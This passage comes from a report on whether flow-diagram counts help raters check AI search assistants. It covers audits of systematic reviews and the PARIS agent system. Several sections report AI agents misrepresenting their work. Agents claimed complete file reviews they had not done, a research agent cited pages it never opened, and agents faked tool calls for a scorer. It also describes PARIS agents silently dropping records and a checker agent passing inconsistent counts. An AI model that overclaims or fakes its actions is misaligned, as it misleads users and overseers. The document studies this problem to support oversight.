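| --- | --- |
| Records identified | 3,819 (3,807 from databases, 12 from other sources) |
| Duplicates removed | 878 |
| Records screened | 2,941 |
| Records excluded | 2,563 |
| Reports sought | 378 |
| Reports not retrieved | 306 |
| Reports assessed | 72 |
| Reports excluded | 66 |
| Studies included | 6 |

Every subtraction is correct, the counts from the five databases add up to 3,807, and the counts for the six exclusion reasons add up to 66. But the number of duplicates, 878, was calculated by subtraction, and the authors couldn't confirm it because they had no list of individual decisions, only categories with a few examples.

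The audit found several errors that the arithmetic had missed. The team couldn't get the full text of six of the 66 excluded reports, so those six belonged under reports not retrieved. Moving them would give 312 not retrieved, 66 assessed and 60 excluded, which also adds up. Crespo-Lessmann and colleagues didn't make the change because they had no list to check it against.

The reviewers had also excluded a trial as paediatric although its participants were aged 30 to 65. This error could be caught because the exclusion file happened to list the trial as an example. Three more eligible trials were missing from the selection with no reason given. Without a log, there is no way to tell whether the reviewers rejected them based on their titles or never found them.

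A new search of PubMed, limited to the original dates, found five more eligible trials, and the review grew from six studies to 15. Six of the nine added studies compared breathing exercises with another active treatment, a sham treatment or a different breathing technique, and five of those six found no significant difference in asthma control or quality of life. The revised review still finds that breathing exercises have some benefit over usual care, but describes the evidence comparing them with active alternatives as more mixed.

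Cochrane requires reviewers to document a decision for every record, but accepts totals alone for records excluded on title and abstract. Writing thousands of reasons by hand would be a lot of work, but the three missing asthma trials could have disappeared during that screening. An assistant's searches often return only dozens of results, and the software already has their addresses, so listing them all would take little work. Reasons are harder to supply because the model would have to write them.

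The respiratory failure review has its decision log in a public repository, and the tumour-test review has a trail of its full-text decisions in an appendix. *PRISMA2020* (Haddaway, Page and colleagues, 2022) describes a free tool that draws the flow diagram from numbers that the reviewers enter. The diagram's boxes can link to other files, so a reader can click on the number excluded and see the records behind it. The paper suggests sharing a list of the documents' identifiers rather than exported search results, because publishing those results might breach a database's terms. In an assistant's record, a rater who clicked on "reports excluded: 6" could get the six addresses.

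The reason logged for dropping a page can still be wrong. If a page is logged as being about younger people, a rater has to open it to check. The rater can do that with a log, but not with only a count of three dropped pages.

### What a pass or a failure tells a rater

The significance of a pass depends on whether the model or software produced the counts. If the model wrote them, a pass rules out a single error, which is useful because one OpenAI search model frequently claimed more sources than it cited. If software calculated them from its own logs, most of the equations were bound to hold.

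Satisfying the equations is no evidence that a record is genuine, and may even be slight evidence that it was invented. Suppose that 10% of records are invented, with counts chosen to satisfy the equations, and that 20% of honest records contain a slip that breaks one. All the invented records pass, but only 80% of the honest ones do, so about 12% of the records that pass are invented, up from 10% of all records.

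A failed equation is more informative than one that holds, because it means either a number is wrong or the record has left something out, such as a second search route or a page that wouldn't open. The rater can then ask which. The answer may still be right, since writing 45 instead of 46 doesn't change the seven pages it cites. Larger failures are more worrying. In *A systematic review of the hybrid machine learning models*, which covers software for finding brain tumours, none of the four equations holds, and a reader can't tell from the totals how many sources the reviewers screened or read.

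## How often do human reviewers' flow diagrams add up?

Nobody seems to have measured this. Researchers who audited published flow diagrams recorded whether each review had one and which boxes were filled in, but they didn't report redoing the subtractions. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from those audits, from individual diagrams that don't add up, and from studies of numerical errors elsewhere in research papers.

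### Audits of flow diagrams

The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme funds reviews that inform health policy. Hind and Booth (2007), in *Do health technology assessments comply with QUOROM diagram guidance?*, examined the 87 systematic reviews of treatments they found among its publications from 2001 to 2005. They recorded whether each review had a flow diagram and whether the diagram showed, at any point, how many studies the remaining citations represented. Booth checked 19 of the reviews without seeing Hind's answers, and the two agreed on the second question for all 19.

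Of the 87 reviews, 43 had a diagram, and only 20 of those connected citations to studies. In the other 23, a reader who subtracts the numbers in the boxes can't tell whether a gap is an error or a change in what the reviewers were counting. Hind and Booth warn that a diagram may confuse readers when its totals clearly disagree, but they didn't count how many had this problem.

The programme made including a flow diagram editorial policy in February 2004. In the three years before that, 23 of 55 reviews had one (42%), compared with 20 of 32 in 2004 and 2005 (63%). More than a third of the later reviews still had no diagram, even though Hind and Booth regarded many of the programme's researchers as highly experienced.

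In *Quality of flow diagram in systematic review and/or meta-analysis*, Vu-Ngoc, Elawady and colleagues (2018) drew a broader sample of 200 random PubMed articles published between January 2004 and August 2015. They kept the 154 that were systematic reviews or meta-analyses, of which 78 had a flow diagram. They checked each diagram for 16 items and gave one point for each item present.

| Item | Share of the 78 diagrams without it |
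| --- | --- |
| Total number of articles identified | 12% |
| Number of studies in the meta-analysis | 36% |
| Reasons for excluding full-text articles | 45% |
| Number of records left after removing duplicates | About half |
| Names of the databases searched | 62% |
| Number of articles from each database | 73% |
| Number of articles found by manual search | 94% |

Some of the gaps may be harmless, since a review that didn't pool its results has no meta-analysis to count. Others make the arithmetic impossible to check. For example, readers can't check the first subtraction if the diagram omits the number of records left after removing duplicates. The scoring also ignored whether the numbers agreed, so a diagram that included every item would have earned all 16 points even if every count was wrong.

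Flow diagrams appeared in 28% of reviews published up to 2009 and 59% of those published later. The diagrams' average score rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance. Reviews with better diagrams tended to have better methods, but the correlation was 0.32, so diagram quality accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in method scores.

More recent audits also don't check whether the counts add up. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* examined how 200 reviews published between 2021 and 2024 described their use of PRISMA, and judged 55.5% of the descriptions inadequate, typically because the reviewers wrote that PRISMA had guided how they conducted the review. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) tested how well AI models could judge which PRISMA items a review had reported. One model reached 78.2% accuracy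 on 120 rehabilitation reviews. But a review can report every count PRISMA asks for and still have counts that contradict each other.

The closest thing to an arithmetic audit of flow diagrams is a check of p-values, the figures used to decide whether a result counts as statistically significant. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* used statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the test results printed beside them. Of 24 reviews with results in a suitable format, ten had at least one p-value that didn't match, and in two of those the recalculated value changed whether a result was significant. An earlier analysis of original studies found mismatches in about half. So arithmetic slips are common in systematic reviews, but the rate for flow diagrams could be quite different because subtracting whole numbers is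 much easier than calculating a p-value.

One published error rate for flow diagrams is too poorly sourced to rely on. MetaReview's *Free PRISMA Flow Diagram Generator*, a web page promoting a drawing tool, cites a 2023 study that supposedly found at least one error in 68% of the diagrams in top medical journals. The page gives no authors, title or journal for this study, and no published study seems to match the description.

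### A diagram in which every subtraction fails

The worst known case is the brain tumour review, *A systematic review of the hybrid machine learning models*. Its text goes through the diagram box by box, so a reader can redo each step.

| Count | What the earlier boxes imply | What the review reports | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records screened | 979 − 402 = 577 | 628 | 51 too many |
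| Reports sought | 628 − 537 = 91 | 72 | 19 too few |
| Reports assessed | 72 − 54 = 18 | 49 | 31 too many |
| Studies included | 49 − 49 = 0 | 31 | 31 too many |

The subtotals inside the boxes are correct. The 979 records are 923 from databases and 56 from registers. The 402 records removed before screening are 201 duplicates, 136 that automation tools excluded and 65 removed for other reasons. The 49 exclusions at the end are 31 irrelevant reports, 16 that weren't systematic reviews and two without full-text access. Someone added up the numbers within each box but didn't compare one box with the next.

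The counts for all the places where a record could end add up to 1,073 (402 + 537 + 54 + 49 + 31), which is 94 more than the 979 records the reviewers found.

A typing error could plausibly explain the last step. The number 31 appears twice, as the reports excluded for being irrelevant and as the studies included. If someone typed the number of included studies into the list of exclusions, the reviewers excluded only 18 reports, and 49 − 18 leaves 31. No similar explanation is apparent from the numbers for the other three steps. Changing the 402 to 351 would make the first step add up, for example, but there is no reason to think that 351 is right.

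The two reports excluded for lack of full-text access are also in the wrong box and belong with the 54 reports not retrieved.

The review is inconsistent elsewhere too. The abstract gives 25 included studies, while the main text gives 31 studies in 27 reports. The abstract lists PubMed, Scopus and IEEE Xplore as the databases, but the methods section lists Google Scholar, Papers with Code, ScienceDirect and Springer. The reviewers conclude that hybrid models classify tumours more accurately than single models. That may be true, but a reader can't tell which studies support it or how the team chose them.

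### Smaller mismatches and a correction

Most of the other known failures are tiny. The flow diagram in *Quantitative somatosensory assessments in patients with persistent pain following groin hernia repair* is off by one report.

*Antimicrobial stewardship interventions involving community pharmacy teams* states that it uses PRISMA 2020's definitions of records, reports and studies. It includes 38 reports, 27 from the main search and 11 from a manual search. Three studies had two reports each, so the 38 reports should describe 35 studies, but the text gives 36. One report may have described two studies, or someone may have subtracted two instead of three.

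*Visualization of the recurrent laryngeal nerve alone versus intraoperative nerve monitoring* compares 13 earlier reviews of thyroid surgery and notes that one miscalculated its total number of studies. One in 13 isn't a usable error rate, because the reviews all concern one operation and the paper wasn't an audit of flow diagrams. The other cases here don't show how common errors are either, since they are known only because they contain errors.

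Reviewers sometimes correct a diagram after publication. The prolotherapy team's *Correction* lowered the number of exclusions from 20 to 18. The reasons for exclusion add up in both versions (2 + 10 + 4 + 4 = 20 and 10 + 4 + 4 = 18), so checking the sum would not have revealed the mistake. The team had retrieved 30 full texts, so the change raises the number left over from 10 to 12. The notice doesn't explain how the mistake happened or give the number of studies included. The team states that its conclusions are unaffected, which is believable because reclassifying two conference abstracts doesn't change any trial's results.

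Software can produce mismatches without anyone making a mistake. *FAQ: Why don't the numbers in my PRISMA flowchart add up?*, a help page from the screening software company Covidence, gives two causes. The team may have exported the diagram before everyone had finished voting on which records to keep, or someone may have merged several references into one study, so that the diagram counts both references and studies.

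A diagram that adds up can reveal a worse problem than any of these. In *Palliative and end-of-life nursing care in Saudi Arabia*, the reviewers screened 234 records, excluded 120 and tried to get the remaining 114 reports. They couldn't retrieve 100 of them, and they assessed and included the other 14. The subtractions are correct, but the review includes only about an eighth of the reports that looked relevant.

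### Why the errors reach print

According to MetaReview, reviewers will immediately flag a diagram that doesn't add up. The brain tumour review and an experiment on how well people notice such errors are evidence against this.

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 people a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure. Half were medical students, and the rest included professors and senior doctors. The report contained 39 discrepancies, pairs of statements or results that can't both be true. The researchers asked participants to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures, and those who recorded their time typically took about 20 minutes.

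Participants missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of them found none. Even the discrepancy noticed most often was missed by 82% of participants. Experience helped a little, but the median participant who wasn't a medical student also found none.

Nine numbers in a flow diagram are easier to check than several tables of clinical data, so readers told to subtract would probably do better on a diagram. Few readers get that instruction, and only 30% of the participants in the experiment said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both main tables. Software that subtracts automatically would remove this problem.

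### The GRIM test

Psychologists have an established, comparable check called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers introduced in *The GRIM Test*. It detects averages that are impossible for the number of people in a study.

*Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding anomalies in data, gives an example. Suppose 25 people rate their mood from 1 to 7, and the researcher reports an average of 6.98. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. A total of 174 gives an average of 6.96, and 175 gives 7.00. No total gives 6.98, so either the reported average or the number of people is wrong.

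The test gets weaker as studies get larger. With 25 people answering one question each, the possible averages are 0.04 apart, so only about a quarter of the values with two decimal places can occur. With 100 people, all of those values can occur, so the test can't detect any errors. But in a flow diagram, an error of one record breaks the subtraction whether the reviewers started with 60 records or 60,000.

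Brown and Heathers could test 71 of 260 articles from leading psychology journals. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible average, and 16 had several. They then asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. Researchers with worse problems may have been less willing to share their data.

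A reporting error doesn't necessarily mean that a result was invented. *Tools of the data detective* attributes an impossible average to probable carelessness and only rarely to dishonesty. A percentage may also look wrong because some patients had missing data and the researchers forgot to mention the smaller group, as Cole and colleagues point out. A reader who checks the percentage against the full group is using the wrong total, a mistake similar to subtracting studies from reports.

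The flags don't always change the conclusion either. In *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, reviewers applied GRIM to 11 animal studies of a possible arthritis drug and found potential inconsistencies in seven. Leaving out all seven didn't materially change the combined results.

Many errors in one place are more serious. In *Statistical heartburn*, researchers reanalysed four papers from one laboratory about diners at an all-you-can-eat pizza buffet and found about 150 inconsistencies, including impossible averages and sample sizes that contradicted each other within and between the papers. Even after giving the original researchers the benefit of the doubt throughout, they found it hard to have confidence in the papers' conclusions.

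### What a failed count is evidence of

A mismatch is informative, though it doesn't show misconduct. The best data come from *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015), which compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones from the same journals. Three scientists looked for discrepancies without knowing which reports had been retracted. One type of discrepancy was a total that didn't match its parts, such as groups of five, five and six patients reported as 15.

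The scientists found discrepancies in 42 of the retracted reports (84%) and 24 of the others (48%). A rule that flagged every report with three or more discrepancies would have caught 70% of the retracted ones and wrongly flagged 34% of the rest. If one report in 100 had a problem serious enough for retraction, about one in 50 flagged reports would have one. That is twice the overall rate, but the other 49 would be false alarms.

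Retraction doesn't prove misconduct either. Of the 50 retracted reports, journals withdrew 23 for misconduct and the rest for honest errors, plagiarism, duplicate publication or unstated reasons. Four of the 23 had no discrepancies.

Arithmetic errors in a flow diagram are probably even weaker evidence of dishonesty than those in a trial report. Few people who invent data think about which averages are possible, but anyone inventing a flow diagram can easily make it add up. Honest reviewers who work from several lists over many months can easily make mistakes. A subtraction error is therefore better evidence of poor record-keeping than of fabrication, and four errors in one diagram, as in the brain tumour review, are strong evidence that the numbers didn't come from a single list of records.

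People who study reporting errors make them too. Hind and Booth's table shows that 46.5% of the diagrams connected citations to studies, but their text gives 43%, perhaps because someone copied the number of diagrams instead of the percentage. Vu-Ngoc and colleagues report in their abstract that 31% of diagrams gave the number of studies in the qualitative analysis, but in their discussion they give the same figure for the quantitative analysis. Cole and colleagues had to correct their comparison of retracted reports because a chart's legend listed the bars in the wrong order.

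That last correction is a useful model. Retraction Watch's *Can you spot the signs of retraction?* (2015) explains that the researchers had already put their raw data online, so they needed only a few hours to apologise, request a correction and direct readers to the data. They think journals should respond to a discrepancy by requesting the underlying data, which honest researchers can supply quickly, but they don't want anyone to discount a trial because it passes some threshold of discrepancies.

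For a systematic review, the underlying data would be the decision log. The brain tumour team could use one to find out in an afternoon whether they screened 577 records or 628. Otherwise, they might have to run the searches again.

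## What happened when AI agents kept the counts?

The best-documented case is PARIS, a system of AI agents that carries out a literature review from the first search to a finished draft. In *PARIS*, Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe building the system, running it on two topics and auditing the files from each run. The counts in the flow diagram agree with each other in one run, but in the other, four files give four different totals for the papers included.

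### How PARIS keeps count

PARIS runs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude work with files and run programs. A lead agent called the conductor starts a separate agent for each step of the review. One agent queries the databases, another (the curator) screens the results, and later ones analyse the papers, write the draft and review it. The agents communicate only through files in a shared folder, and the conductor checks each agent's file before starting the next one.

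PARIS instructs its search agent to log every query with its number of results and to flag duplicates instead of deleting them. The curator scores each record from 0 to 10 and gives a one-sentence reason. It accepts records that score at least 4 and refers doubtful ones to a person. These decisions make up the decision log. PARIS's rules call for recounting the final totals from this log, because copying the total from the curator's summary had produced errors during development.

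At the end, the reviewer agent compares the counts in the draft with the decision log. Any inconsistency is a critical fault, and the draft can go through three rounds of revision.

Most of this depends on a language model following written instructions. Ordinary code downloads the full texts and can calculate a quality score for the collection of papers, but the rules for removing duplicates and checking counts exist only as prose. The conductor checks only that a file exists and has the right form, so an agent that ignored half its instructions can still pass.

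### Run 1: counts that add up

The first topic was how AI chatbots affect university students' learning, and every agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5. The run had two rounds of searching. This table splits the published totals by round, and every row and column adds up.

| Step | First round | Second round | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records identified | 240 | 248 | 488 |
| Duplicates removed | 48 | 52 | 100 |
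| Records screened | 192 | 196 | 388 |
| Records excluded | 86 | 152 | 238 |
| Reports assessed | 106 | 44 | 150 |
| Reports excluded | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Studies included | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The conductor recounted the decision log at every step, and Cruz and colleagues found no disagreement between the files that recorded the screening.

The diagram looks less complete beside the search log. The run was set to collect about 200 papers, so in the first round the search agent took only the first page of results for each query. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, reported between 18,336 and 94,521 hits per query. Those totals were inflated because OpenAlex matched the search words anywhere in a paper's text. The agent logged them, but the flow diagram starts from the 240 records the agent captured.

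The shortcut affected the evidence. Of the 79 papers accepted after the first round, only one was published before 2023, and none tested the older kind of chatbot that follows fixed rules or retrieves stored answers. The researcher learned of this from the quality score and its accompanying report, and chose to search again. The final collection had 19 papers from before 2023. The first round's counts were correct and gave no reason for a second search.

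The diagram also has no boxes for reports sought or not retrieved. PARIS had the full text of only 56 of the 100 studies it included, so it never opened at least 44 of the 150 reports that the diagram lists as assessed. Under PRISMA's definitions, those reports belong in the "not retrieved" box. Without those boxes, readers can't check that reports sought minus reports not retrieved equals reports assessed. This is one of the two equations that can fail when software logs each event separately.

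The design gives a person the final decision on doubtful papers, but in Run 1 the researcher handed that decision back to the conductor, the second time telling it to decide for itself. The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule, applied it to all 72 doubtful papers and went against the curator's recommendation on 15. For the first 48, it fetched 41 abstracts and read two full papers, so "assessed" often meant reading an abstract. It recorded a reason for each decision, and the run's files show that the researcher had delegated the job. But PARIS doesn't distinguish delegated decisions from human ones, so a reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell that a model had made all 72 decisions.

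Other numbers in Run 1 were less reliable than the flow counts. One agent counted 13 studies of chatbots that predate large language models and two others counted 19, because they defined the group differently. The reviewer agent also caught an error in the draft, which stated that all but one of the studies in one section tested newer chatbots, when the data showed 22 newer, one older and one mixed.

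Cruz and colleagues disclose that Claude conducted Run 1 and also wrote the account of it from the run's files. They plan to release those files but hadn't done so when they published. Until they do, the finding that no count drifted rests partly on Claude's description of its own work.

### Run 2: four totals for one review

The second topic was AI tools for systematic reviews, and every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The curator's summary gave 114 included papers, its table of papers by theme added up to 117, its decision log had 125, and the dataset that all the later agents used had 123. During the run, an agent drew a figure using the numbers from the table by theme.

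Cruz and colleagues traced why the log has 133 records and the dataset has 131. When an agent combined the records into one file, it lost two accepted papers and one rejected paper, and it added a duplicate. Each file is consistent by itself, because subtracting the included papers leaves eight exclusions in both (133 − 125 and 131 − 123), but the eight records differ. In the log, they are seven doubtful papers and one off-topic paper. In the dataset, the duplicate replaces one of the doubtful papers.

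The reviewer agent missed all of these discrepancies and recommended accepting the draft with minor revisions, although its checklist required comparing the counts with the decision log. Cruz and colleagues found the discrepancies by comparing the files themselves.

A more serious loss happened before the decision log began. The search agent's web tool cut responses short, so the agent captured only the first five or six records from most of its 25 OpenAlex queries. It also dropped results it considered off-topic without logging them. The vitamin D record had the same problem with ten unlogged results, but here nobody knows how many were missing. The first equation can't be checked because the surviving figures are approximate, with about 285 records captured and about 137 left after removing duplicates.

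Run 2 included 94% of the records it screened, compared with 26% in Run 1. The narrow topic probably explains some of the difference, but most of the records that would have lowered the 94% were already missing. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the search had been unusually precise.

The curator didn't screen abstracts either, because the web tool returned one-sentence paraphrases instead. These were typically 68 characters long, which is shorter than many titles. A reader couldn't tell this from the entry "Records screened: 131".

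### Did recounting make the difference?

The recount may not explain Run 1's consistent totals, because the runs differed in other ways. Opus 5.5 is a newer and stronger model than Sonnet 4.6. Run 1 used release 0.5 of PARIS, which introduced the recount, while Run 2 used a mixture of 0.4 and 0.5. Run 1's conductor also told its agents to check their own work with scripts, which the standard instructions don't require. Each topic was run only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

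A comparison within Run 2 is more useful because it separates counting from everything else that differed between the runs, though it is only one example. The curator logged 125 accepted papers, then wrote a summary that gave 114. The model, release and decisions were the same for both numbers. A program that counted the log's rows would have given 125 every time.

Recounting wouldn't have solved Run 2's other problems. A program could have reported 125 papers from the log and 123 from the dataset, but someone would still have had to compare the two counts and find the missing papers. The off-topic results were never logged, so no recount could have recovered them.

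Cruz and colleagues conclude that numbers written by language models were the least reliable part of a run. They recommend recalculating every number in such a report from the dataset and plan to replace the search agent's instructions with a program that fetches every page of results and logs every record. For an assistant that answers one question, the search software can already save most of these events.

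### Agents' accounts of what they read

No one seems to have directly tested whether models count their own actions accurately. The closest evidence is a handful of runs in which an OpenAI search model reported more sources than it cited. More researchers have studied the related question of whether agents tell the truth about what they read.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on reviewing sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The instructions asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers then compared the agent's final response with the transcript of its actions. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

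| Outcome | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 36% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of the 1,140 runs, and in 80% of those they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. All the files fit together in every model's context window, so length didn't force the agents to skip any.

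Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had warned the user.

When the instructions required subagents, the Claude and GPT models more often covered every file. But among the runs that were still incomplete, the share that misled the user rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. An assistant whose lead model sees only its subagents' summaries could have the same problem.

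These rates probably don't carry over to web search. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they made demanding on purpose after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably, and they mostly used Claude Opus to develop them. The agents were also supposed to read everything, whereas a search assistant is supposed to skip most of what it finds. But a record of a web search would contain the same kind of statement. "Reports assessed: 13" is a claim about which documents an agent read, and agents often make such claims falsely when nobody checks the transcript.

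Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards responses that look complete, though they didn't test this. To correct similar false claims by its o3 model, OpenAI had trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete runs.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied seven systems that write research reports with citations and found that one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna with web search, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. At that rate, an assistant that cited seven pages on vitamin D would have opened one or two. Luna may have seen some text from the pages it didn't open, because OpenAI's search tool passes extracts from results to the model. Still, a record that counted all of its cited pages as "assessed" would be wrong about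 most of them, unless it had the separate line for pages cited from the snippet alone.

Singha Roy and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a report's conclusions went further than its sources justified. Luna was one of the two best systems by that measure, although it opened few pages. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited several times as many documents as Luna and overstated its conclusions most often. The researchers do think that reading the full documents helps, but a rater who ranked systems by the number of pages assessed or cited could easily get the order wrong.

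*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) provides weaker evidence because it concerns predictions instead of past actions. Language models proposed words in an automated search and estimated how likely each proposal was to reach the top 100. They overstated those chances by a factor of 4.8 to 9.3. Keeping the best proposals from each round improved the search but did not make the estimates more accurate.

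All this favours taking the counts from a log that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which tests AI agents, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. An agent that can fake a tool call can fake a search or a page visit. Changing a search log that the search tool's provider keeps on its own computers would be much harder.

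### Tools that already export a flow diagram

Some commercial products for systematic reviewers produce the flow diagram automatically. Cruz and colleagues list Covidence, Rayyan and DistillerSR, based on the companies' own documentation. Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, says its review tool supports PRISMA 2020, tracks the searches, records a reason and a supporting quotation for every exclusion, and exports the diagram with the finished report.

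The quotations are the most useful part for someone checking the work. Elicit claims that its AI keeps 97% of relevant papers when it screens abstracts. The other 3% would appear in the diagram as ordinary exclusions, but a reviewer who reads the reason and the quotation has some chance of spotting them. Elicit's announcement gives no figures on how often the diagram's counts are right.

Elicit also argues that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are unusable for systematic reviews because they don't follow a fixed process with documented exclusions. In its view, PRISMA is a property of the process and can't be added to a finished output. Elicit has a commercial interest in saying so, and Cruz and colleagues argue instead that only a report can comply with PRISMA, not a tool. But Elicit is right about the counts, as Run 2 of PARIS shows how hard it is to reconstruct totals once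 the records are gone.

The nearest thing to the proposed flow record already exists in Consensus, a search engine for academic papers. Its Deep Search feature writes an answer and attaches a diagram of how it found the sources. The librarian aarontay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, described an example:

| Step | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Found by 20 queries | 1,004 |
| Found by following citations | 43 |
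| Total | 1,047 |
| Removed because they were duplicates or had no abstract | 333 |
| Remaining | 714 |
| Removed for "low semantic relevance" | 141 |
| Remaining | 573 |
| Selected for the answer | 50 |

The subtractions are correct, and a reader can click on the steps to see the queries. Consensus also marks whether it used each cited paper's full text or only its title and abstract, a distinction Luna's citations need.

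The diagram gives the least information about the exclusions that matter most. It combines duplicates, which are harmless to remove, with papers that have no abstract, which might have been relevant. The last step removes 523 papers solely for ranking below the top 50. The ranking uses relevance, citation counts and journal reputation, but aarontay points out that its workings aren't visible and that paper 51 might have been the important one. Repeating a search a few minutes later gave a slightly different ranking, though the top 10 to 20 papers were mostly the same.

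Undermind, a competing product, revealed almost nothing about its search process at the time. aarontay preferred it anyway for the quality of its results.

### Proposed reporting rules

Several groups have proposed extending PRISMA to cover reviews done with AI tools. Holst, Moenck and colleagues published the PRISMA-trAIce checklist in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* in December 2025. They describe it as having 14 items, but their table lists 17.

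Under one item, reviewers should show in the flow diagram, for each stage where they used AI, how many records the AI excluded and how many records people excluded. PRISMA 2020 already has a similar footnote, but it groups all automation tools together. Holst and colleagues separate tools that follow fixed rules, such as software that removes duplicates, from AI systems that judge whether a paper is relevant. Under this item, the report of Run 1 of PARIS would have to attribute all 72 decisions on doubtful papers to the model.

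For a search assistant, the distinction would separate results that filtering code removed from those that the model received but didn't use. It wouldn't show whether the counts were right. Holst and colleagues adapted their items from existing guidelines for reporting AI research. They didn't use a formal consensus process or test the checklist with users, and they call it a proposal.

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, analysed 888 papers about automating systematic reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of the papers about software products reported no evaluation of how well the software worked, compared with 9.3% of the papers about language models. Some of that gap arises because researchers who build a system usually test it, while those who buy one may only mention it in passing. Either way, a paper with no evaluation gives readers no evidence that the software made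 good decisions.

Zabaleta and Lin classified 118 language-model papers as entirely positive, but 52% of those still described at least one way the system wasn't reliable enough for its intended use.

Their framework has a checklist for every review that uses AI, plus five levels of technical detail. A reviewer who uses an off-the-shelf product reports its name, version and settings. At the top level, for systems of several agents, the reviewer also describes how the agents hand work to each other and provides audit logs covering all of them. Such a log could have shown where Run 2 lost three records and gained a duplicate.

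A commercial search assistant doesn't fit neatly into these levels. To its user, it is an off-the-shelf product, which would put it at the lowest level, where very little is required. But it may contain several agents that pass summaries to each other, and only the company that runs it has the logs. Zabaleta and Lin partly address this by calling for more thorough evaluation, at any level, when a system is proprietary, when its decisions can change which evidence a review includes, or when people check little of its work.

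## Would the record help raters judge an answer, or only make it look thorough?

A rater could use a flow record to check that the counts add up, or to decide which of the unused sources to open.

Software is better than raters at checking the sums, because it can do the four subtractions on every answer and, unlike the readers in Cole and colleagues' experiment, won't overlook a discrepancy. Raters need to see the result only when a sum is wrong, since invented totals can pass every check.

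The record would be more useful for deciding which dropped pages to check than for judging the assistant's choices, because a rater has to open a page to find out whether the assistant was right to drop it.

### How many excluded sources would a rater have to check?

Suppose an assistant excluded 300 sources, 15 of them (5%) by mistake. If a rater checks 20 at random, the chance that all 20 were correctly excluded is about 0.95^20, or 36%, so the rater has about a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 59 checks.

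This formula allows the rater to pick the same source twice. Without repeats, 20 checks find a mistake about 65% of the time, and 54 are enough to find one 95% of the time.

Raters also have to recognise the mistake. If they notice only half of the wrong exclusions they open, each check has a 2.5% chance of finding one.

| Random checks | Chance of finding a mistake (5% per check) | Chance of finding a mistake (2.5% per check) |
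| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% |
| 119 | 99.8% | 95% |

If a rater checks 20 of the 300 sources and finds no mistakes, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 14%, or roughly 40 sources.

At two minutes a page, 59 checks would take about two hours, which is too long for one answer. A rater can save time by looking where mistakes are likely. Suppose the assistant opened 60 of the 300 sources before dropping them, and all 15 mistakes are among those 60. Then 20 checks within that group would almost certainly find at least one mistake. But checking only opened sources would miss a good trial that the assistant rejected on its snippet.

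Someone evaluating the assistant, rather than a single answer, can spread the checks across many answers. Three checks on each of 20 answers make 60, which is enough to detect a 5% error rate in the system, but not enough to judge any one answer well.

Random checks make less sense for short records. In the vitamin D example, the assistant excluded 31 results at screening. If two of those were mistakes, ten random checks would have a 55% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 24 checks, so the rater might as well skim all 31 titles.

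All of this requires a list of the excluded sources. If the record gives only a total, such as "300 excluded", the rater has no sources to pick from and can react only to the size of the number.

### Do people open the sources they already get?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a PRISMA-style record helps people judge AI answers, so the evidence comes from studies of citations and of displays of an AI system's work. It suggests that many people wouldn't use a list of excluded sources.

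In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups got relevant links, and others got links taken at random from other participants' questions.

Participants checked a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and checking just meant hovering over the citation number to see the link's address. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust more than random ones. Participants who checked tended to trust the answer less, but this could be because doubtful people are more likely to check.

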